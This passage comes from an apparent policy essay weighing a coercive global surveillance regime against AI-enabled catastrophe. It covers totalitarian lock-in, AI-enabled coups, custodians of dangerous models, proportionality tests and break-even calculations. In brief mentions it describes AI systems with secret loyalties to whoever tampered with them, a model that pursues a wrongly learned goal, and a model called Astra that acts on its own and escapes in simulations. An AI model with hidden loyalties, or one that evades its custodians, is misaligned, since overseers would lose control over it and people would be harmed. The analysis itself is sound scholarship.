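Totalitarian governments demand the complete submission of everyone they rule. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years of rule. If a world government killed the same share of its subjects, about two billion people would die, well above Bostrom's threshold for devastation of 1.2 billion deaths.

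In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years because it lost a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. In extracts on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan explains why succession has been difficult. A totalitarian state outlives its founder only if the next leaders also believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, future leaders have to learn about them to avoid falling dangerously behind, and what they learn undermines their belief. He concludes that the main dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

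Lock-in happens when nothing is left that can remove or reform a regime. The table lists four things that have ended or softened past tyrannies and describes what might happen to each under a global regime with AI surveillance and automated enforcement.

| Check on tyranny | Past example | How a global regime could weaken it | What might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Allied armies defeated Nazi Germany | No rival government exists | Parts of the regime might break away |
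| Elite defection | Some Soviet troops refused to attack during the coup of August 1991 | Machines replace soldiers, police and clerks | The people who maintain the machines |
| Revolt | Crowds helped bring down communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 | Surveillance finds the organisers early | Sudden unrest that nobody organised |
| Succession | Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's terror | An AI system keeps following the founder's instructions | Faults in the system, or disputes over what the instructions mean |

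Rival states matter even if they never invade, because they give people somewhere to go. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because so many of its citizens were leaving. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". They would also have no better-run country to compare their own with.

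AI might change defection more than any other check on a coercive regime. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to govern. These people can refuse, so a dictator who expects them to has to be somewhat careful. A ruler who uses AI for all of this work has much less reason to fear refusal. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves whoever tampered with it.

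Rulers have long tried to avoid the succession problem by extending their own lives. 80,000 Hours mentions Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, who spent millions of state dollars on life extension, which reportedly produced a yoghurt drink. AI offers a different solution, because a ruler could leave instructions to a system that could run indefinitely, and engineers could use error correction to keep its goals from changing. The system might still fail to carry out his wishes if it had learned the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Even then, his subjects would not necessarily be any freer.

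### How long a global tyranny might last

The first row of the table shows the result if each of the four checks has a 1 per cent chance of ending a tyranny in any given year, independently of the others. The other rows remove foreign rivals and then weaken the remaining checks.

| Situation | Years until it is as likely as not to have ended | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks, 1% each | 17 | Practically none |
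| No foreign rivals, the other three at 1% each | 23 | Practically none |
| No foreign rivals, the other three at 0.1% each | 231 | 5% |
| No foreign rivals, the other three at 0.01% each | 2,310 | 74% |

Removing foreign rivals adds only six years to a regime's life if the other checks still work, so a global regime would not automatically be permanent. To last for centuries, it would have to make defection, revolt and reform by a successor all very rare. But Caplan's account suggests that these checks are not independent. If officials defect and successors lose faith because of the example of freer countries, then abolishing those countries weakens several checks at once, and the second row is too optimistic.

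80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help resistance movements by making it easier for people to share information in support of them. This might matter under a regime that only inspected computer clusters, but it would matter much less if everyone wore a device that could read their screen.

Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism are little more than guesses. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. In a shorter version of its page, it describes Caplan's figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and says the real risk is much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual.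 Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since a tyranny that lasted 1,500 years would fit Caplan's description without being perpetual. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on the same page, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it eventually ends.

Neither estimate measures how much a coercive global regime raises the risk, which would be the more useful number for premise 6. 80,000 Hours divides the path to stable totalitarianism into three steps: a totalitarian regime emerges, comes to dominate much of the world, and entrenches itself. The second step has always been extremely hard. Even the Mongols controlled only about 20 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people. If an authority could already overrule every government, a tyrant would only have to capture that authority to complete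 the second step.

If the three steps had chances of 50, 5 and 20 per cent over some long period without such an authority, the combined risk would be 0.5 per cent. If the authority existed and had a 10 per cent chance of falling into a tyrant's hands, and entrenchment remained 20 per cent likely, the risk would be 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a regime could quadruple the risk of lasting tyranny even if it were 90 per cent likely to stay out of a tyrant's hands.

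### Whether emergency powers come back

Supporters might answer that governments have taken extraordinary powers before and later given them up. Narayanan and Kapoor's American examples partly support this. Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), adds two cases in which the threat was real. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was dealing with terrorists when it carried out the surveillance that Edward Snowden later exposed. Barak thinks in hindsight that neither trade of freedom for safety was worth it.

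This handful of cases suggests that ending emergency powers takes, roughly, courts, elections, a press that can publish embarrassing documents, and sometimes another country to flee to. Snowden handed over his documents in Hong Kong and then settled in Russia, but a global regime would have left him no country to flee to. Because the cases are few and come from one country, they can't establish how often emergency powers outlast the emergency.

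National experience could also exaggerate the danger. A president who declares an emergency already commands an army and a police force, while international bodies usually have to borrow both from their members. 80,000 Hours describes the enforcement available to institutions such as the United Nations as slow and uneven. A weak inspectorate would be hard to use for tyranny, but it also couldn't make a reluctant government search its citizens' homes, which premise 5 requires. The regime would therefore need stronger powers than existing international bodies, which are fairly harmless because they are weak.

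Deciding which governments get a vote would also be a problem. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic, and 80,000 Hours reports that the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago. If every government had one vote, autocracies would hold about half the votes from the start. Giving votes only to democracies would avoid this, but the excluded governments would be more likely to resist.

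Elections to a world parliament might help less than one would hope. The Cato Institute argues that world government would worsen voter ignorance. A Belgian voter already has little reason to study her own government's policies, because her vote almost never decides anything, and in a world election she would be one voter among billions.

### Whether a few custodians would be safe

Powerful AI would still exist under the regime, which would need AI to analyse the monitoring data and might keep the most capable models in a few guarded places. There is a good argument for having few such places. If each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of it in a year, the chance that at least one holder does so is 63 per cent with 100 independent holders and 1 per cent with a single holder. A single holder could also afford better guards.

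Guarding a dangerous technology against outsiders doesn't stop insiders from leaking it or seizing control of it. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, passed information to the Soviet Union, although Bostrom notes that the Soviets would have built a bomb within another year or two anyway. Soviet nuclear weapons were under central control throughout the coup of August 1991, but that control passed for a while to the plotters. Bostrom mentions that at one point they held all three of the briefcases from which Soviet leaders could authorise a launch.

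Unlike a nuclear bomb, which stays where its owners put it, an AI model may act on its own, as OpenAI's Astra did in AISI's simulations. Simulations don't prove that a guarded model would escape. But a custodian that used such a model to run a worldwide monitoring system would have to connect it to an enormous number of computers rather than isolate it.

If the only custodian fails, nobody else has an equally capable model to respond with. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share frontier systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. They expect leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials to be the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and these are also the people most likely to run a global regime. Their advice conflicts with strict nonproliferation, because each additional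 holder is another place from which a model can leak. If each of ten holders has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent. People who worry more about terrorists than about coups will therefore want fewer holders.

Barak objects to any monopoly on intelligence, whether it belongs to a government, a safety-minded company or a well-behaved AI. He credits America's long success to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been virtuous or brilliant. He also doubts that anyone can reach a decentralised future by centralised means, and compares the attempt with revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. He works on AI safety and says the risks are real, but his essay doesn't work through the case of a single small model that could start a pandemic.

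Barak's history of computing illustrates the conflict. In the 1960s, many on the American left hated computers, which were huge and which they associated with the military. A group of hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could liberate people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak worries that AI is moving in the opposite direction, towards ever larger data centres. An algorithmic breakthrough could let people run powerful AI without a large data centre, much as the personal computer let them use a computer without a mainframe. That would remove the concentration of power he fears, but it would also make premise 1 true.

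### War over joining

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each would have to accept the regime or face pressure to do so. The force that the MIRI draft allows against outsiders might work on a small country with one data centre, but a nuclear power that expected the regime to become permanent would have a strong reason to resist while it still could. If imposing the regime had a one in 50 chance of causing a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll would be 20 million, before counting any lives the regime might save.

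The argument from vulnerability does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, for this purpose alone, a superpower dominant enough to impose controls on everyone else in an emergency would theoretically be sufficient, though he does not recommend this. But a government that saw a rival approaching such dominance might act against it before learning what the rival would treat as an emergency.

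A half-finished regime could be worse than none. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better domestic surveillance would increase a government's control over its population without settling any dispute abroad. States seem likely to build the domestic half of the system first because they need nobody's permission to do so. If they did, the result might be several tightly controlled blocs that are better able to fight each other.

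### Whether the regime would raise the risk it is meant to lower

Maxwell Tabarrok, who also doubts that new technology shifts the balance between attack and defence much, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. He considers only its effect on humanity's chances of survival, not on freedom or happiness. Its officials could not prevent catastrophes unless they stayed in power, so they would come to treat opposition as a threat to humanity. They would also have a reason to hold back harmless inventions, because new industries create rich people who want political influence, as Europe's merchants once did.

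Officials would want the most dangerous technologies for themselves. They would need AI to analyse the surveillance data, and they would need weapons to put down rebellions. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter any state from rebuilding its own. Tabarrok adds that nothing would keep the regime focused on preventing catastrophe. Most countries pay farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful. They do so because farmers gain a lot and everyone else loses only a little. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over eight billion people, who would each notice it even less.

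He also thinks faster progress can make people safer. In the simplest version of his argument, Bostrom's urn contains one black ball and one white ball that protects against it. Someone who draws one ball at a time has a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black one first, and is then in danger until they draw the white one. Drawing faster shortens this dangerous period, and drawing both balls together eliminates it. A regime that slowed all research would make the dangerous period longer.

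The weakness in this argument is that protections take time to deploy after they are invented. Scientists could discover a plague and its vaccine on the same day, and one person could release the plague long before factories had made a billion doses. Selective delays could also help, since controls that delayed the plague by ten years and the vaccine by two would give defenders eight more years. Tabarrok replies that governments are bad at telling the two kinds of research apart, and that the people most likely to obey a ban are those doing useful work. Frey's examples partly support him, since the Soviet system was better at building rockets than at finding new uses for computers. A global authority might likewise be better at making weapons than at encouraging the scattered experiments that often produce protections.

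Tabarrok gives good reasons to expect a powerful regime to misbehave, but he doesn't show that its misbehaviour would kill more people than the attacks it prevented would have. If a million people could each start an untreatable pandemic, even a corrupt and stagnant world government might improve humanity's chances of survival. His argument is much stronger where the danger is uncertain, because the incentives he describes would exist from the start.

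### Gains, limits and the regime that might come anyway

Bostrom concedes most of the drawbacks, including that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He also lists benefits besides preventing catastrophe. Better enforcement could reduce crime and with it the need for harsh punishments, and people might trust strangers more. A global authority could prevent ordinary wars, cut military spending, promote trade and deal with environmental problems that no single country can solve.

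A reader of Caplan's 2005 post reasonably pointed out that a world government would lack the foreign enemy that would-be despots usually use to justify their powers. But the regime would always have a substitute, because it would exist to stop people from building weapons in basements, and officials could never prove that nobody was doing so.

A narrow mandate might limit the abuse. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It does not support a world authority on taxes or education. That restriction would be easy to write into a treaty, but cameras that can recognise a bomb can also recognise a banned book, so it would last only as long as someone could enforce it against the people running the cameras.

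Divided powers are meant to provide that enforcement. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which the system works only if several independent bodies give permission, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose there are five such bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency. If all five must agree, an abuse has a 0.001 per cent chance of going through, but a justified intervention has a 23 per cent chance of being blocked. If any three are enough, those chances are about 0.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively.

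The second arrangement looks attractive, but a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an intervention would be too high if the regime had to stop 99.99 per cent of attacks. The calculation also assumes that the five bodies decide independently. If one political movement appointed the heads of three bodies, those three keys would provide no protection. Bostrom thinks such a system may be technically possible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

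His last reply is that refusing to build the regime might not prevent tyranny. After a few cities were destroyed, frightened governments could create a much harsher regime than people would have designed in calmer times. If building a careful system now prevented that, it could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely without the careful system, and the regime that followed would have a 40 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Waiting then carries a 4 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. Even if the careful system always prevented the catastrophe, building it would reduce that risk only if the system had less than a 4 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny itself.

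Whether a coercive global regime is worth its dangers depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Caplan thinks people tend to overestimate such risks. He says few of the problems that seemed intolerable in the twentieth century really were. Countries that did nothing in particular about poverty often became rich, while some that took extreme measures against it starved. One of his most frightening scenarios is that exaggerated fears of doomsday lead to a world government, which then becomes totalitarian. He applies the same caution to his own warning, saying that anyone his chapter makes afraid for their future is taking him too seriously.

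If the catastrophe were only 1 per cent likely, the careful system would need to have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Nobody has operated anything like it, so nobody could show that it met that standard. Building it and leaving it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would not remove the danger either, because a government would be most tempted to switch it on during the crisis that he hopes careful planning would prevent.

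## Choosing a proportionate response under uncertainty

Governments have to choose a policy before they know which of the six premises are true. If they build a coercive global regime and defenders would have coped without it, they will have risked lasting tyranny for nothing. If they leave powerful AI alone and attackers have the advantage, a great many people may die. Judges face a smaller version of this problem when a government restricts someone's freedom to prevent a harm that may never happen.

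### The proportionality test

Proportionality is the requirement that a restriction work, be no harsher than necessary, and cost less than the harm it averts. Lawyers call these three parts suitability, necessity and balance. Stone Sweet and Mathews, in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace the method from Germany to the rest of Europe, several Commonwealth countries and Israel, and to treaty bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court used it to decide whether Britain could keep sanctions on Eugene Shvidler, a businessman whose assets it had frozen after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), the judges had to answer four questions:

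1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim? (suitability)
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim? (necessity)
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the general interest? (balance)

Suppose a government bans publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on tests of how much it helps people make biological weapons. Preventing a plague is an important enough aim, so the ban passes the first question.

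UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that, to prove a measure suitable in court, a government only has to show that it logically furthers its goal. The ban does, because a terrorist who can't download the model has to get it some other way. But officials should also want to know how much difference the ban would make. One country's ban would not stop companies elsewhere from publishing, and several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. It also could not recall existing models or stop newcomers from training their own after a breakthrough.

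The ban would therefore mostly give people more time to adapt, which can be very valuable. In the earlier example of a country upgrading 3,600 hospitals and utilities, a one-year ban that worked everywhere would extend the adaptation buffer from four months to 16. Average exposure would fall from 14.2 months to 5.6, provided the engineers kept working during the ban.

Necessity is harder to show. The government could instead make developers wait a year before publishing, give approved researchers access to the weights, or require DNA companies to check their orders. Those checks would not stop someone who owned a DNA synthesis machine, so the government could argue that they don't fully achieve its aim. UK Human Rights Blog notes Lord Reed's warning that judges should not substitute their own opinion for the legislature's about exactly where to draw a line. Even so, a permanent ban would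 be hard to defend until someone shows that a temporary ban combined with order checks would be inadequate.

Whether a ban is proportionate depends on what the model can do. The large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear sign that they helped novices complete the core steps, so banning models of similar ability would avert little harm. If a repeat trial found that a newer model raised novices' success from 5 to 50 per cent, the case for a ban would be much stronger.

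Restricting free models would hurt universities, small businesses and everyone else who uses them. Safety researchers outside the big companies would lose the chance to examine the best models properly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that if many products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. Worms spread easily in the 2000s, for example, because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

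A temporary ban could pass this test if it covered only models that had shown a dangerous ability in a trial. But as models with that ability became cheaper to build, the ban would become more burdensome and less useful, so a legislature would have to repeat the assessment regularly.

Courts may also relax the proportionality test when they are most needed. In Shvidler's case, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, the majority upheld the sanctions despite their severe effect on his rights, holding that an aim of vital national importance may justify a measure that advances it less directly. Hardly any aim is more vital than preventing a billion deaths, so by this reasoning a government could defend measures only loosely connected to that aim. Lord Leggatt dissented, and Public Law for Everyone compares the decision with *Liversidge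 v Anderson*, a wartime case in which most of the judges deferred to the Home Secretary over detention without trial. A world authority might not have an independent court above it.

### Extraordinary interventions

A rougher test, which doesn't need a court, uses three signs of an extraordinary intervention from Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Such an intervention may be precautionary, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal governance. It needn't do all three, but the more it does, the better its justification must be. They also consider a precaution more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the danger.

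A ban on open-weight models would have the second mark however carefully a government wrote it, because the burden would fall on developers and honest users. The government could avoid the other two. The ban would not be purely precautionary if officials waited for a trial to demonstrate the dangerous ability, and it would not bypass normal governance if a parliament debated and passed it. A US president, however, might try to impose it through emergency economic powers.

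Waiting for demonstrated harm would be a terrible policy for a pathogen that could kill a billion people in its first outbreak. A trial with a harmless virus is a useful compromise, because it can show that novices have the ability before anyone dies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle favours restrictions supported by evidence the public can inspect, but it doesn't clearly favour doing nothing, since the people an attack would kill could reasonably object to bearing that risk.

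### Planning against the worst case

If the probabilities are unknowable, a government could ignore them and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would sensibly choose B.

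Maximin is less sensible in general. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, adapting the philosopher John Rawls, therefore recommends the rule only under four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
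- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic. Hopster says that everyone who works on precaution seems to agree on this point.

The first condition plausibly holds for AI. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. The third holds too, since a plague that kills over a billion people is unacceptable. The fourth is less clear because, although an engineered plague is a realistic threat, nobody has shown that a cheap model could enable a novice to make one.

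The second condition fits a global surveillance regime badly, because most people care a great deal about privacy, self-government and the medicines that better AI might help discover. Checks on DNA orders meet it well, since they burden honest customers very little. Maximin is therefore most convincing for precautions that demand little sacrifice, which few people oppose anyway. Sunstein similarly objects that the argument risks being trivial, since people might as well pay a dollar if it can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe.

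Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some circumstances. In the later article, he says it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely significant losses. A society that spent whatever it took to remove every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90 per cent likely. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples.

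For the choice between building and refusing a global regime, maximin gives no clear answer.

| Choice | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Build the regime | An attacker kills billions anyway, and the survivors live under a permanent tyranny |
| Refuse to build it | An attacker kills billions, and frightened governments then create a permanent tyranny |

The two worst outcomes are about equally bad, so the rule can't decide between the options. If the regime always stopped attacks and refusing it never led to tyranny, the choice would depend entirely on whether mass death or permanent tyranny is worse. The rule would then unreasonably require someone who thought tyranny slightly worse to refuse the regime even if an attack were almost certain, and someone who thought mass death slightly worse to build it even if the chance of an attack were one in a million.

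Coercive global governance is a precaution that creates an uncertain danger of its own. Sunstein lists this kind of danger among the serious problems with maximin. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further, arguing that no single decision rule can capture what precaution involves. Probabilities may be hard to estimate here, but ignoring them leads to worse decisions.

### A break-even calculation

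A government can sometimes choose well with only a rough idea of the probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. A government could use the same method to calculate how likely offence dominance must be for the regime to be worth building, and then consider whether the real probability is clearly higher or lower.

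The numbers here are invented. In an offence-dominant world, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent without the regime and 0.2 per cent with it. In any world, the regime adds a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of lasting tyranny. The two outcomes are equally bad, and running costs don't count. If *q* is the probability that the world is offence-dominant, the regime prevents 0.8 × *q* percentage points of catastrophe risk a year and adds 0.3 points of tyranny risk. It pays only if

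*q* > 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 per cent

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Probability of offence dominance at which the regime breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe | 19% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 75% |
| The regime adds only 0.1% a year of tyranny risk | 12.5% |
| The regime cuts catastrophe risk only to 0.6% | 75% |
| Running costs are as bad as another 0.1% a year of risk | 50% |
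| Resilience has already halved catastrophe risk, and the regime removes four-fifths of the rest | 75% |
| The regime adds 0.9% a year of tyranny risk | Never breaks even |

The row on resilience matters because advocates of a regime often compare it with doing nothing. If better hospitals and checks on DNA orders cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the regime can prevent only 0.4 percentage points of risk instead of 0.8, while the danger the regime itself poses stays the same.

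A regime looks even worse if it outlasts the threat. Suppose attackers have the advantage for ten years before defenders catch up, but nobody manages to end the regime for 50 years. It would prevent about 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk in total and add about 15 percentage points of tyranny risk, so it would do more harm than good even if attackers were certain to have that advantage.

Adding up yearly risks works only over short periods. Over a century in an offence-dominant world, the chance of at least one of the two disasters is 63 per cent without the regime and 39 per cent with it. In a world where defence keeps up, the chance is zero without the regime and 26 per cent with it. The regime then breaks even when the probability of an offence-dominant world is about 52 per cent, well above the original 37.5 per cent.

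One could try to avoid estimating *q* by using minimax regret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule as comparing each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight, then picking the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Building an unnecessary regime adds 0.3 points of yearly risk. Failing to build a necessary one leaves the total at 1 per cent instead of 0.5, a regret of 0.5 points. Building is therefore the better choice under this rule, however unlikely offence dominance is. But if resilience has already halved the catastrophe risk, the regrets are 0.3 for building and 0.1 for refusing, so refusing is better.

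Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole approach. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records or models for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. They are right that the difference between an estimate of 37.5 per cent and one of 40 is no reason to build a world government. But the calculation can still show which disagreements matter. Someone who puts *q* between 1 and 10 per cent should oppose this regime under most of the assumptions in the table, while someone who can only place it between 5 and 80 per cent gets no clear answer.

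The model also leaves out the chance of a war over joining, the danger that the regime loses control of its own AI, and attacks that are horrible without being catastrophic. It treats the choice as permanent, although a government might learn more by waiting. The 1 per cent risk applies only if many people already have the capability and some of them would use it. If the capability can spread that widely only after a breakthrough with a 50 per cent chance of happening, attack would have to be 75 per cent likely to beat defence afterwards for the combined probability to reach 37.5 per cent.

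### Preparing controls in advance

Waiting to learn more is a poor plan if governments can't act in time on what they learn. Bostrom points out that the nuclear powers have achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort, although everyone accepted that the danger was real and disarming could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. By the time one reluctant country is ready to sign an agreement, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom also imagines a blogger explaining how anybody could use last week's laboratory result for mass destruction, which would leave almost no time to negotiate.

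This is why he considers surveillance capacity kept on standby. To illustrate how such a system might be abused, he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police can switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect this rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and any later government that panicked or wanted to silence its critics could use them.

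Whether standby capacity is worth this danger depends on how quickly attacks follow a discovery. Suppose that, if a breakthrough comes, it arrives in year 20 and gives attackers the advantage. A standby system adds 0.1 per cent a year to the risk of tyranny while it is off, and works as soon as somebody switches it on. Governments without one need five years to build the regime. The catastrophe risk is 1 per cent a year, as before, if attacks come slowly, and 50 per cent over the first five years if they come fast. In both cases, a working regime removes four-fifths of this risk and adds the usual 0.3 per cent a year to the risk of tyranny. The table shows the total risks over 25 years.

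| Policy | No breakthrough | Breakthrough, slow attacks | Breakthrough, fast attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the regime from the start | 7.5 points | 8.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Keep it on standby | 2.5 points | 4.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Build it afterwards | 0 | 5 points | 50 points |

If attacks are fast, standby is better than building afterwards when the breakthrough is more than 6 per cent likely. That threshold rises to 83 per cent if attacks are slow. Bostrom's timing argument is therefore strong for something like easy nukes, where attackers begin destroying cities within weeks. It is weaker if attackers need months in a laboratory, or if Amodei is right that a biological attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible.

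The figures rest on favourable assumptions about standby systems. A worldwide surveillance network that nobody had ever fully used might fail on its first day, and its tyranny risk might be closer to 0.3 per cent than 0.1 per cent. It would be much safer for governments to keep a smaller capacity ready, such as a legal power to halt sales of synthetic DNA for three weeks or an agreed procedure for postponing the release of a model. A tyrant could misuse these too, but couldn't use them to watch people in their homes.

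### Making emergency powers harder to abuse

A trigger is a condition that has to hold before officials can use a power. "A grave threat to security" is a bad trigger because the government that wants the power can declare that such a threat exists. A better trigger would be a published trial in which novices using a freely available model completed the main steps of making a virus, with a second team confirming the result. Officials could be allowed to delay publication on modest evidence, but to inspect private computers only on very strong evidence. But trials take months, and a secret breakthrough wouldn't trigger anything until somebody noticed it.

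Expiry dates force a government to justify a power again, but they work only if legislators are willing to let unnecessary powers lapse. If legislators have a 90 per cent chance of renewing an unnecessary power at each yearly vote, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten votes. If the chance of renewal is 99 per cent, which is plausible when nobody wants to take the blame for the next attack, the power has a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Surveillance equipment can also stay in place after the law authorising it expires, so the law should require officials to remove the equipment and delete the data.

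Independent reviewers can check whether the trigger occurred and whether a milder measure would now be enough. They need access to secret evidence and protection from dismissal by the people they review. Shvidler's case suggests that even independent judges may give a government wide latitude on vital matters. Reviewers might do better if they had to publish a prediction of what the measure would achieve and later compare it with the result.

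Divided control, such as the several independent permissions Bostrom suggests, makes it harder for one faction to misuse the power. It also takes time, which is a serious problem if the reason for having standby capacity is that there may be only hours to act. One solution is to make an emergency measure easy to start but hard to continue. A single body could impose it for 72 hours, after which it would lapse unless several others agreed. The MIRI treaty draft similarly lets one official tighten the limits for 30 days. A 72-hour measure would work for a pause in DNA sales, but it is riskier for surveillance because that is long enough to find and arrest the opposition.

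Together these safeguards might make a limited power over a few companies acceptably safe. They are much less reassuring for a system that can watch everybody, since whoever captured it could also watch the judges, legislators and reviewers.

### Four possible worlds

The best response depends largely on whether a breakthrough occurs and whether attack beats defence. The table lists measures that are defensible in each case.

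| | Defence keeps up | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | Oversight of frontier developers and short delays before publication | Better protection of model weights, temporary limits on open weights above a tested threshold, and strict control of dangerous materials |
| Breakthrough | Rapid repairs, with defensive AI for organisations that can't afford it | Emergency control of materials and research, with expiry dates, and wider monitoring only if nothing milder would work |

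If no breakthrough occurs and defence keeps up, a ban on open weights would do more harm than it prevented. A company would still need a large cluster to train a dangerous model, so governments could find the company and arrange for defenders to use the model before anyone published it.

If attack has the advantage over defense but there is no algorithmic breakthrough, controls on a few developers can delay the spread of powerful AI. The delay can't last forever, because the capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. Governments would have to use that time to build later barriers to an attack, such as checks on everyone who sells DNA or the machines that make it.

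If defence keeps up, a breakthrough would be unpleasant for a while, but monitoring home computers would be disproportionate, because it would take years to arrange and the worst of the danger might have passed by then.

The argument for a coercive global regime applies only if a breakthrough occurs and attack has the advantage, and even then it depends on the other premises. If an attack required ordering DNA, for instance, governments should control DNA orders before they start reading people's screens.

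Officials don't know which of these worlds they are in, so they have good reason to begin with measures that help in all four. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" list includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Bostrom, who takes the worst case much more seriously, suggests starting with better tracking of biological materials, background checks in certain laboratories, disease monitoring and better systems for whistleblowers. People could support nearly all of these measures whatever they think of world government.

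It would also be worth funding research into which scenario is true. Researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models, test hacking models against networks with active defences, and track what it costs to train a model of a given ability. This work would cost very little compared with a mistaken ban or a plague.

Choosing a policy for open-weight models is harder because the best one differs between the four worlds. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour promoting these models, since wide access helps defenders and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. They admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and want policymakers to be ready to change course. But a government can't recall models that have already been published. Testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and delaying release if the results are bad, keeps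 more options open than either free publication or a permanent ban.

### The premise that divides the two camps

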